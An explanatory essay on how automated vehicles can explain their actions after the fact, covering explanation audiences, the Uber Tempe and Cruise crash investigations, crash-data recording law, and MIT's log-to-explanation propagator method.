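# Automated vehicles that explain their own actions after the fact

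## What does it mean for an automated vehicle to explain itself, and to whom?

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Such vehicles sometimes act in ways nobody around them expected, and some researchers in robotics and computer science are trying to build vehicles that can explain those actions from their own data. An after-the-fact explanation, also called *post hoc* or *ex post facto*, is an account of why an action happened, given once the action is over. Researchers have not agreed on what such an account must contain. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) finds no easily reusable definition of an explainable autonomous system and advises designers to ask every group with a stake in the system what it needs to know.

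Suppose an automated car with one passenger is travelling along a dry city street at 40 km/h when it brakes hard and stops. The road ahead is empty. The driver behind cannot stop in time, hits the car and hurts her neck. The car braked because its software classified a plume of steam rising from a vent in the road as a pedestrian.

The passenger wants to be told at once, in a sentence or two, that the car braked because it detected what it classed as a person in its lane, and that it will move off when the lane is clear. That is of little use to an engineer at the manufacturer, who needs to know which component first produced a wrong output, from which sensor readings, in which software version, and whether the same thing will happen at the next vent. A police officer or an insurer asks who or what was in control, how hard the car braked and when, and whether it was lawful to stop there.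 The injured driver wants to know whether the crash would still have happened if the software had worked properly, or if she had kept a longer distance. Her compensation may depend on the answer, so she also needs to be able to dispute it. People who share the street with these cars care less about a single stop than about how often it happens and whether anyone has fixed the problem.

Researchers have sorted these audiences in several ways. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses three classes: end users and society at large, technical groups such as developers, and regulators, including insurers. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses four, with a separate group for car company executives. *IEEE P7001*, by Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), describes a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE, since published as IEEE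 7001-2021. The draft has five audiences: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The injured driver fits awkwardly into this scheme because she counts as a bystander. As Winfield and colleagues describe it, the machine must identify itself to bystanders as a machine, give them warnings and disclose what data it collects. She has to go through an investigator or a lawyer to learn why the car stopped.

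Much of the research does not specify who the explanation is for. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) examined 135 papers on this point and found that only 67 identified an audience.

### Where the reasons sit in the software

The engineer's question is about the driving software, which in the traditional design is a chain of separate modules. The perception system turns data from cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and their positions. A prediction module estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses a path and speed, and the control module converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. In the steam example, perception mistakes the steam for a pedestrian in the lane, prediction estimates that the pedestrian will stay there, the planner chooses a stop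 and control applies the brakes. An engineer who has the stored messages between the modules can trace the error back to the first false message, which came from perception, since the other three modules worked correctly on the input they had.

Another design replaces the chain with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or the driving commands themselves. One motive is that a modular system loses information at each handover. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists that loss among the weaknesses of modular systems, along with overreliance on predefined rules and brittleness in ambiguous situations. But engineers could also inspect a modular system at those handovers. A single network may contain no object list where they could find the false pedestrian, unless its designers trained it to produce one alongside the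 path.

A neural network, whether it drives the whole car or only recognises objects, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers. Training on examples adjusts those numbers until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Each decision comes from many numbers acting together, and each number also contributes to many other decisions. Nobody writes in a rule such as "stop for pedestrians", and usually no single number represents one. ResNet, an image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and uses some 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture, according to *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), an MIT doctoral thesis on machines that can report and defend their own behaviour.

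An engineer could print out every operation the network performed at the moment of braking. Gilpin would call that printout complete because it describes the network's working accurately, but nobody could read it. People can follow a two-line summary, but it leaves out most of what determined the output, so it is a poor guide to what the network will do with the next picture. Modular cars have the same problem because their perception systems typically rely on trained networks too. The stored messages show that perception labelled the steam a pedestrian, but the reason lies in the network's operations, which people can't read.

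### Record, justification, explanation, forecast

People use the word "explanation" for at least four kinds of statement.

A log can record exactly what a vehicle did without giving any reason for it. For example, it might show that the brake command went to its maximum at 14:02:07 and that the speed was zero a second and a half later. The IEEE draft separates records from reasons in its scale for accident investigators. At level 2, a machine logs its sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs with time stamps. Level 3 adds its high-level decisions, and only level 4 adds the reasons for them. Winfield and colleagues report that the people drafting the standard argued over whether a log is enough. An explanation puts the log in context, but the system generates that interpretation itself and may introduce bias or error. The worry is fair, though someone with the tools and time still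 has to interpret a log that comes without an explanation.

Gilpin defines a justification as a description of whether something is right or reasonable. Passengers often want a justification for what the vehicle did. *NARRATE* (2026), which presents a dataset of experienced Australian drivers' accounts of their own decisions, starts from the premise that passengers need to know why a manoeuvre is appropriate. Courts want justifications too. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives a sample log entry recording that a vehicle crossed its lane boundary by 0.2 metres to avoid an obstacle, and that this was within the acceptable limit for an emergency. The entry contains a measurement, a reason and a verdict, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

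Gilpin defines an explanation, in the strict sense, as a justification that also describes the causes, context or consequences of an error, a failure or a stable state of the system. In software engineering, an *error* produces an incorrect internal state, and a *failure* is incorrect external behaviour that has consequences. The false pedestrian is an error, and the stop in moving traffic is a failure. If the steam had risen over the pavement, the same error might have gone unnoticed.

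Under Gilpin's definition, every explanation contains a justification, but it seems safer to treat them as separate. An engineer can know precisely why the car stopped and still find the stop unacceptable. The planner's choice was justified given the object list it received, but the car's behaviour as a whole was not.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on a shorter definition of explanation, "an assignment of causal responsibility", from Miller's 2019 survey of what people look for in explanations. Any event has many causes, and people narrow them down by asking why the car did one thing instead of another. If someone asks why it stopped instead of slowing down, the answer is that the planner's rules require a stop for a person in the lane. If someone asks why it stopped at this vent and not at the one a street earlier, the answer may be that the steam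 was thicker. Both answers can be true, but neither would satisfy someone who had asked the other question.

Some of the most popular tools for explaining trained models do not yield causes in this sense. Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, compared the evidence that vehicle safety standards call for with what six kinds of method can produce. The standard ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain in which a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which results in an error that can spread through the system. SHAP, the most common method in a survey of 84 papers that they cite, ranks input features by importance. In one of their driving examples, a change in brightness caused the failure, but SHAP ranked it eighth. Even a well-computed ranking does not show what caused what. The comparison covers only the form of the output, and Priyadershi and colleagues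 note that a method that does produce a chain may produce a wrong one.

A forecast describes what the vehicle will do next, or would do in an imagined situation. The IEEE draft treats forecasting as a separate function for users. At level 3 a robot can answer "why did you just do that?", and at level 4 it can answer "what would you do if…?" A passenger can check a forecast of the next manoeuvre by waiting. People can also forecast correctly without understanding causes, as when someone who has noticed that the car stops at steaming vents predicts the next stop without knowing why it happens.

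### Reasons made afterwards and reasons stored at the time

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) classifies explanations by whether they come before, during or after the event. Some driving models write a reasoning trace, a text about the scene and their choice, before or with their driving output. Priyadershi and colleagues describe a format with fields for the action, its target and the reason. If the vehicle stores that text and a crash investigator reads it a month later, the explanation is hard to classify because it dates from the moment of braking.

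Whether an explanation was stored at the time or computed later affects its value as evidence. Hindsight cannot have influenced a stored trace. An explanation computed from the logs a month later can draw on more information, including the damage to both cars, but its author knows how the event ended. Neither kind is guaranteed to give the true reasons. A network can output the words "stopping for pedestrian" alongside a braking command even if the words played no part in the braking.

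### Faithful and plausible

A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the action, while a plausible explanation is one that a person finds convincing. An explanation can be either one without the other. Suppose a car stops for some other reason while a man is walking along the pavement, and the screen tells the passenger that the car braked for him. She looks out, sees the man and accepts the explanation, although it is false. A message about scattered LiDAR returns above the road surface might be faithful but convince hardly anyone.

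Asking people whether an explanation sounds reasonable cannot show whether it is faithful. Gilpin points out that a system may give a reasonable description of a decision that rested on unreasonable rules. When an explanation sounds absurd, the fault may lie in the decision or only in the component that described it. Gilpin also holds that it is unethical to simplify the description of a complex system to raise people's trust in it. To find out whether the stated reasons are the real ones, researchers have to experiment on the driving system itself, for instance by removing the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes.

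Leue and colleagues ultimately define an explanation as provably correct information that measurably helps someone understand. They think this standard is attainable because engineered systems correspond to models from the ground up, although they grant that a system's surroundings are harder to model completely correctly. The argument suits conventional software that engineers have specified line by line, but it is much less convincing for a trained network, because there is no such model of the network's reasons against which to prove an explanation correct.

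### What the "self" adds

Self-explanation, broadly defined, covers any explanation that comes from the vehicle's own software or records rather than from a human analyst alone. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review of 105 papers, defines it more narrowly as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. Each explanation must contain the important features of the situation, at least one reason, and the steps of the behaviour. The review uses "runtime" loosely enough to include forensic analysis of a complex failure well after the event.

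According to Beyer and colleagues, the "self" in "self-explaining" mostly means that the system initiates the explanation. Ideally, it detects when an event calls for an explanation and gives one to the person concerned without waiting for a request. They exclude logs that sit in memory until an analyst opens them, as well as methods that only rank features.

They accept a separate component that monitors the main system, and count it as part of an extended system. Leue and colleagues are stricter and require the system that explains to be the same as the system being explained. By their rule, a monitoring computer from an outside supplier gives the car a self-explanation only if the system is defined as the whole car rather than the driving software. An investigator would probably care less about how the system is defined than about whether the explaining component can read the driving software's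 internal values or only its outputs.

Beyer and colleagues also propose a scale of explanation. At level 0 there is none, and at level 1 people can get an explanation while the system runs. A level 2 system detects for itself which behaviour needs explaining. A level 3 system fits the explanation to the audience, as a car would if it gave its passenger one account of the stop and the engineer another. Level 4 adapts the explanation in response to questions, and level 5 covers all behaviour, past, present, future and hypothetical. Only 24 of the 105 papers met their definition, many of them as concepts, and no working system got beyond level 2. Two of the level 2 systems concerned driving, one running on a model car and the other in a simulator.

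The search behind these figures ended in April 2025 and used terms such as "self-explanation" and "self-diagnosis". It may well have missed driving models that produce reasoning traces, since their developers rarely describe them in those words.

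## What do crash investigators have to go on today?

Crash investigators work mainly from recordings. What they can learn from these depends on what the manufacturer chose to store and how much its engineers will explain. One of the earliest and best-documented cases is the crash on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a test vehicle run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide street in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own driving software to a Volvo XC90 SUV, and a safety driver, trained to take over when the vehicle erred, sat at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took twenty months to complete its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

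### Tempe, second by second

The street was dry and lit. The SUV was doing about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand through lane, and Herzberg was crossing from its left. Uber's software logged the label it gave her and the path it predicted for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from LiDAR) | Stationary |
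| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane, beside the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The software predicted an object's path from a goal tied to its label and from its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already seen it. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably continue along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were.

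That accounts for the pattern in the table. Just after most label changes, the software treated Herzberg as a stationary object outside the SUV's path. If the label then lasted a few tenths of a second, the software instead predicted a vehicle or bicycle heading up the left lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the SUV, although she was walking towards its lane the whole time. The software didn't assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while it kept the pedestrian label, which it never gave Herzberg.

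At 1.5 seconds she was partly in the SUV's lane, and the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. The software now registered an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software first held back the brakes for one second, a step Uber called action suppression. Uber had added this step because it feared false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the safety driver time to take over, but no sound alerted the driver that it had begun.

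Uber had designed the software to brake up to its limits after the pause only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gently. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. The safety driver had been looking down towards her phone for about five seconds and had looked up a second before the crash. She turned the wheel with 0.02 seconds left, and the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

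Judging by the report's figures, the one-second pause appears to have contributed far less to the death than the preceding four seconds of wrong predictions. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the SUV was about 22 metres from her. By a rough calculation, if the software had started braking at once but kept to its own limit on how fast the braking force could build up, the SUV would still have hit her at around 30 mph.

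Harder braking might have been enough even then. Uber switched off Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software drove. In Volvo's simulations, that system acted 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so they probably overstate the system's performance somewhat. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, later sent a standard XC90 towards a moving dummy on a closed course, and the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

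The NTSB had published a rougher account, its *Preliminary Report*, two months after the crash. That report put the first detection about six seconds before impact and said the label changed from unknown object to vehicle to bicycle. It omitted the repeated switching between labels, and the wrong predictions make little sense without that detail. It put the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before impact and, citing Uber, said such braking was not available under computer control. The one-second pause was missing, as was the braking that the software could still do within its limits. The report also described the system as "not designed to alert the operator", but according to the final report the alarm sounded just before impact. Fortune (2018) reported that the car's automatic braking system had been off, which fits Volvo's system but describes Uber's poorly.

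### What the log contained and what Uber had to explain

Almost everything in the table came from Uber's log. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a supporting technical document, Uber gave the investigators a summary of the relevant data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had registered. The three-person group responsible for the document included Uber's chief of staff for the project and a technical adviser from Volvo. The NTSB normally includes the companies concerned as parties to its investigations, and nobody else knew the software well enough, but this meant that the company under investigation helped interpret its own evidence.

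The investigators could check only part of that evidence independently. Volvo's standard control modules had stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their records of speed and other movements agreed with Uber's log. The modules stored nothing about labels or predicted paths, so the investigators had no independent way to check those parts of the log.

Uber also had to supply most of the reasons for what the system did. The log shows that the label changed at 2.6 seconds and that the predicted path became stationary at the same moment. To connect the two, an investigator has to know that the system was designed to discard an object's tracking history when its label changed. The log also shows a second without emergency braking, but Uber had to explain that the delay was meant to guard against false alarms. The system's own diagnostics didn't help, because every component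 had worked as designed and they reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

There is still no satisfactory explanation for why the software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. The final report at one point gives the absence of a crosswalk as the reason. Elsewhere it describes software that could identify pedestrians anywhere but would not expect them to cross between crosswalks, and it attributes the wrong labels to the difficulty of recognising objects. The second account seems more likely, but it does not identify what in the sensor data produced "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds and "other" at 1.5.

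At the investigators' request, Uber also ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. Uber reported that the newer version labelled Herzberg correctly when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. By Uber's account, it also predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the time of that impact. Uber had by then removed the braking pause, kept the tracking history when a label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. But it tested these changes together with others, so the result does not show which of them would have saved her. Researchers have since tried to automate this kind of search for causes in recorded failures, and at MIT, Gilpin later simulated the Tempe crash to test a vehicle whose parts check each other's reports.

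The investigators needed Uber's engineers much less to establish what the safety driver had been doing. She told them she had been monitoring the tablet that showed the software's status. The tablet's records showed no interaction in the 19 minutes before the crash, and records from her phone and a streaming service showed a video playing for the whole trip. An inward-facing camera filmed her looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving.

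The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the vehicle operator's failure to watch the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The agency investigates to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and federal law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. A bereaved family that sues therefore has to establish the facts again.

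### A full record and a partial account

The record was good in both the Tempe crash and the San Francisco crash five years later. The company in Tempe cooperated, but the one in San Francisco did not tell regulators everything in the record.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the technical cause, reported that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The software's response to a side impact was to move the taxi out of the traffic lane instead of keeping it stopped.

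Cruise had video of the dragging by the next morning, when its staff met state, federal and city officials. They played the video, or tried to, over connections that sometimes failed, but did not mention the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to let officials see the dragging for themselves in the video. It found poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but no proof of intent to deceive. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly because it said the company had misrepresented the safety of its vehicles. The department also said Cruise had not shown it the full video at the first meeting, which Cruise disputed.

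The written reports are easier to judge than the meetings. Cruise's first reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) left out the dragging. In September 2024, the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. That November, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

Better logging would not have prevented this, but an explanation sent straight from the vehicle to the regulator might have, because nobody at Cruise could then have chosen which half of the event to describe. Cruise would still have written the software that produced the explanation, though. The taxi had also misclassified the collision as a side impact, so an explanation based only on what its software registered at the time might have made its response look sensible.

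### What ordinary recorders store

Test vehicles such as Uber's carry far more recording equipment than the cars people buy. Most new cars have an event data recorder, a small memory, usually in the airbag controller, that saves a few seconds of data when it senses a crash. US rules do not require a recorder, but any that a manufacturer installs must record the vehicle's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake was on during the five seconds before the crash, as well as the change in speed during the crash, seat belt use and airbag timing. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash period to 20 seconds and raises the sampling rate from two to ten times a second. Compliance was originally due to start in September 2027.

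These recorders date from a time when people did the driving, so the list has no entry for what the sensors detected, how the software classified it or which manoeuvres the planner considered. The recorder saves data when an airbag deploys or the car's speed changes abruptly. Hitting a pedestrian may cause neither, so the crash may go unrecorded. In Tempe, the Volvo's airbags did not deploy.

Even so, a single pedal reading can overturn the first account of a crash. In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crashed into a brick house and killed a 76-year-old woman in her front room. The driver told police that he had the self-driving software turned on. Condon (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, that the NTSB found he had pressed the accelerator all the way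 down, overriding the software. That largely tells police who was in control, but not why he pressed the pedal, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake leaves the same reading as one who means to speed up. The finding was also preliminary, and the Tempe case shows how much can change before a final report.

In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, drove into stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The NTSB (2026) found no record of braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before impact, and attributed both crashes partly to drivers relying too much on the automation. An engineer would need to know whether the system failed to detect the stopped vehicles or detected them but classified them as harmless, as driver-assistance systems often do with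 stationary objects to avoid false alarms. The lack of braking is consistent with both. Ford stressed that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise, according to *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026).

United Nations Regulation 157, in force since 2021, requires a recorder specifically for automated driving in cars that can keep their lane on motorways while the driver attends to something else. This recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, makes an entry when the automated system is switched on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre, starts a manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe stop, has a severe failure or registers a collision. Each entry has a date, a time accurate to within a second and the software version. The recorder must be able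 to hold 2,500 entries, which the drafters took to be about six months' use.

Some entries also have a field for the reason. If the system asked the driver to take over, for example, the field might show that the driver was unavailable or that the system had failed. These reasons are limited because they explain a change of control but not the driving itself. If the car in the steam example had been using such a system, the storage would show that an emergency manoeuvre began at 14:02:07 and that the system was driving, but nothing about a pedestrian or steam. A clock accurate to one second also could not have separated the last five rows of the Tempe table.

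### The ethical black box

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, who studies the social effects of computing, proposed a more ambitious recorder, modelled on the flight data recorder. They argued that every robot and autonomous system, including driverless cars, should carry one that continuously stores its sensor data and the relevant internal state of its controller. Without such a record, they thought, nobody could establish why a robot caused an accident or hold anyone to account for it. They also pointed out that people trust aviation partly because independent bodies investigate its accidents thoroughly and publish what they find. A recorder in a car is of little use without a similar body to examine its data.

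Uber's log already contained much of what they wanted. The ethical black box would have added a common format and access that did not depend on the developer. Aviation investigators know what kinds of data a flight recorder holds before they recover it, whatever the make of aircraft. In Tempe, investigators needed Uber to summarise the data and play it back. Winfield, Jirotka and others published a draft open format in 2022, but it was for social robots, such as those used in care homes. Cars would be harder because their cameras and LiDAR produce far more data than anyone can keep indefinitely. Manufacturers also regard the internal state of their software as a trade secret, and a car's location data can reveal details of its owner's private life.

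Buyers and regulators can use IEEE 7001, the transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft, to specify in advance how much such a recorder should contain. They choose the level of transparency a system must reach for each audience, and an assessor can use the same levels to grade the finished system. On the draft's scale for accident investigators, Uber's log comes close to level 3, because it included labels, predictions and plans as well as raw inputs. The rule about discarded history belongs at level 4, which requires reasons, and investigators had to turn to Uber for roughly that level of information. But the standard sets no minimum level for cars, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

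### What the law requires in late 2026

The main rules in force in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China require data, and in some cases require a company to give an account of what happened. None of them requires an automated vehicle to give reasons for its driving.

In the United States, the main federal requirement to report crashes comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 and last substantially revised in June 2025. It applies to automated vehicles and to driver-assistance systems that both steer and control speed, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. Under the 2025 version, manufacturers and operators have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or injure a pedestrian. The form has a section for a narrative of events, where Cruise left out the dragging, but no question about why the software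 acted as it did.

The public may not learn much from the reports either. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* (September 2026) describes how the website Electrek matched redacted Tesla reports to two crashes in Arizona and Florida in October 2025. In each, a Tesla stopped on a busy freeway, another vehicle ran into it, and both drivers died. The reports suggest that driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact, but they don't show why the cars stopped.

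According to Skores, the NTSB found that no federal rule requires partial automation systems to record crash data, and that manufacturers therefore often cannot properly report crashes involving these systems. The NTSB has recommended compulsory recording and automatic crash notification, but it cannot require them. State law sometimes goes further. California requires automated vehicles to preserve the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, and manufacturers to keep it for three years. Thirty seconds would have covered the whole Tempe sequence, but the stored sensor data need not include the labels and predictions that the software derived from it.

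European Union law has required event data recorders in all new cars since July 2024. The data must be anonymous, and authorities may use it only for accident research and analysis. This protects drivers but makes the data less useful for settling an individual claim. A separate 2022 regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles requires that the vehicles record data about the driving system and that manufacturers report safety-critical events to the authorities.

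Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions about them in listed fields such as credit, employment and public benefits. The Act leaves driving software mostly to vehicle legislation, so the injured driver in the steam example could not use Article 86 to find out why the car braked.

She may get more from the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026 to products sold after that date. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and to present it in a form that is easy to understand. If the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes the product was defective. This is still not a duty to explain, but it gives manufacturers a financial motive to have an intelligible account ready.

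Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals more directly with what went wrong at Cruise. Under the Act, a company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false information about safety, and the penalties are heavier if someone later dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors who, like the NTSB, investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame. Most of this depends on further regulations, and the government has aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. For trials, an official code of practice advises companies to record sensor and control data at least ten times a second.

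China's national standard GB 44497-2024, which took effect in January 2026, requires a data storage system for automated driving. It covers more than the UN's list of events, since the recorder must also store information about the vehicle's surroundings. China's 2021 rules for road tests come closest to requiring companies to give reasons. After a serious crash, the company running the test must submit a written analysis of the causes within days of the official finding on responsibility. The company's engineers write that analysis, and the rules do not specify how they should verify it.

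A UN working party approved a draft regulation on automated driving in January 2026 and sent it to a vote in June. The draft covers much more than motorway lane keeping. To get a vehicle approved, manufacturers would have to present a structured safety argument, and they would then have to monitor their vehicles in use and report serious events. UN vehicle regulations take more than six months to come into force after a vote, so in late 2026 manufacturers must still follow Regulation 157, whose reason field covers only changes of control.

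## How can a vehicle's log be turned into an explanation?

In the Tempe investigation, people had to connect the log to the reasons for the car's actions, and Uber supplied most of those reasons. A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) called "The Car Can Explain!" set out to automate that step with a program that reads a car's records after a trip and prints what happened and why. Computer scientists Gerald Sussman and Lalana Kagal lead the project, and Toyota has helped pay for it.

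On the web page for their project, *The Car Can Explain!*, Sussman and Kagal consider cars whose driver and software share control, so either could be accountable for a crash. The car's explanation has to be simple enough for a distracted driver, with enough rigorous detail behind it to hold up in a legal dispute. They also expected engineers to use such explanations for debugging.

Gilpin did much of the early work as a doctoral student. *Getting Up to Speed on Vehicle Intelligence* (Gilpin and Yuan, 2017) presented a first version of the method, and a chapter of Gilpin's thesis describes the method in detail. In a 2018 talk, *Software Governance and Automobiles*, Gilpin contrasted the goal with the "check engine" light, which warns a driver that something might be wrong but doesn't identify the problem. *The Car Can Explain!*, an entry on the website of MIT's computer science laboratory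 (CSAIL), still gave the same aims in June 2025, and Gilpin has continued to use the project's name at UC Santa Cruz.

### From messages to intervals

The method starts from the log of the car's CAN (Controller Area Network) bus, which connects the small computers that run parts such as the brakes, engine and steering. The log records the messages these computers send each other. Each line has a time, a code for the part concerned and one or more values.

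The slides for Gilpin's 2018 talk *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving* show three log lines from a simulated Toyota Prius. At 93.795 seconds, the line with code B1 gives a speed of 81.83 km/h for both front wheels, and the one with code B3 gives 24.24 km/h for both rear wheels. Neither line records a skid, but a car's wheels roll at roughly the same speed unless some of them are slipping, so a gap of more than 57 km/h suggests that one pair was slipping.

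A vehicle's log contains too many readings for a person to find many events by reading it. The simulator in Gilpin's thesis records a snapshot of nine readings every 0.005 seconds, or 12,000 snapshots a minute. The program first smooths the readings by averaging them, so that sensor noise does not look like an event. It then uses edge detection to find the moments when a condition starts or stops holding, such as when the driver begins to brake. Successive snapshots that all satisfy the condition form an interval.

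The rules for this step are short, and some are crude. As printed, the rule for turning right checks whether the steering reading is increasing. It would therefore mistake straightening the wheel after a left-hand bend for a right turn, and miss a long right-hand bend in which the driver holds the wheel steady. The thesis is also inconsistent about the brakes, since its text gives 1 as the reading for braking but its printed rule tests for 0. If the running program used the wrong value, it would label braking as not braking and vice versa.

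The program next compares the intervals' timing, using a set of relations that the computer scientist James Allen defined. One interval can come before another, meet it, overlap it, start with it, finish with it, fall during it or equal it. Suppose a car turns from second 3 to second 8 and brakes from second 4 to second 6. The braking falls during the turn, so a search for braking during a turn finds it and ignores braking on straight roads. Gilpin calls the result an "interval of interest".

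By this point the program can list the trip's events in order. For example, it can report that the car slowed after the driver braked, but the order alone does not show that the braking slowed the car. The program needs a description of how cars work to identify the cause.

### Rules that describe a car

The simplest description uses no numbers. In his doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Johan de Kleer represented each quantity by how it was changing: increasing, decreasing, not changing, or changing in an unknown way. These values can be added, so two increases make an increase, as do an increase and no change. An increase and a decrease make an unknown change, because we don't know which is larger.

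Gilpin extended this vocabulary for cars. Brake parts "tighten" or "loosen", since it isn't clear what it would mean for a caliper to "increase", and other terms describe direction and position. The program then needs rules that connect the quantities. Under one rule, a wheel's rotation rate rises when its tyre pressure falls, and vice versa. A soft tyre lowers the axle, which shortens the wheel's rolling radius, so the wheel has to turn faster to travel at the same speed. Some cars use this effect to detect soft tyres.

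Many rules support a firm conclusion in only one direction. If the brake pads engage, the wheel slows, but a wheel may also slow because the car is climbing a hill. After a crash, investigators usually know the effect and have to infer the cause, so their conclusions are less certain. Gilpin describes this as abductive reasoning, which means inferring the likely explanation for an observation.

The software that holds the rules is a propagator network. In *The Art of the Propagator*, Radul and Sussman (2009) build such networks from cells and propagators. A cell stores information about one quantity. A propagator is a small program that reads some cells and adds what it computes from them to others. A cell can combine partial results from several calculations, whereas a stored value in most programming languages comes from only one.

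Their example is a building of unknown height. Someone drops a barometer from the roof and times the fall at between 2.9 and 3.1 seconds, which puts the height between 41.2 and 47.2 metres. Comparing the building's shadow with the barometer's gives 44.5 to 49.0 metres. Both results go into the same cell, which keeps only the heights that fit both, from 44.5 to 47.2 metres. The rules also work in reverse, from height to fall time. A fall from at least 44.5 metres takes at least 3.0 seconds, so the network can rule out the shortest of the original timings.

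The network can also record which premises each value depends on. In the example, the lower limit comes from the shadows and the upper limit from the stopwatch. Radul and Sussman, in *Revised Report on the Propagator Model*, explain that a user can identify an unsuccessful approach by its premises and ignore it without disturbing the rest. If the stopwatch turned out to be faulty, the user could drop the timing and return to the shadow estimate. For a car, the program explains why a quantity has a certain value by following this record back through the rules to the measurements.

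Gilpin's mechanical model represents each part of a car as a propagator and each connection between parts as a cell. The brake pedal acts on a booster, the booster on a master cylinder, and so on through the anti-lock brake module to the wheels. Similar chains run from the steering wheel and the throttle. The program takes the changes in the log over one interval, enters them in the matching cells and uses the rules to fill in the others.

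In a printed example from ordinary braking, Gilpin queries the program about the hydraulic pressure in the anti-lock brakes. The program outputs that the pressure is increasing, based on the sum of the changes in the front brake pressure and the booster, and traces both to the recorded change in braking. When she queries the left front wheel, the program outputs that its rotation is decreasing, and the only premise is that the log shows a change at that wheel. This only identifies where the value came from, although Gilpin says it pinpoints why the wheel slowed. An explanation would have to derive the slowing from the brakes.

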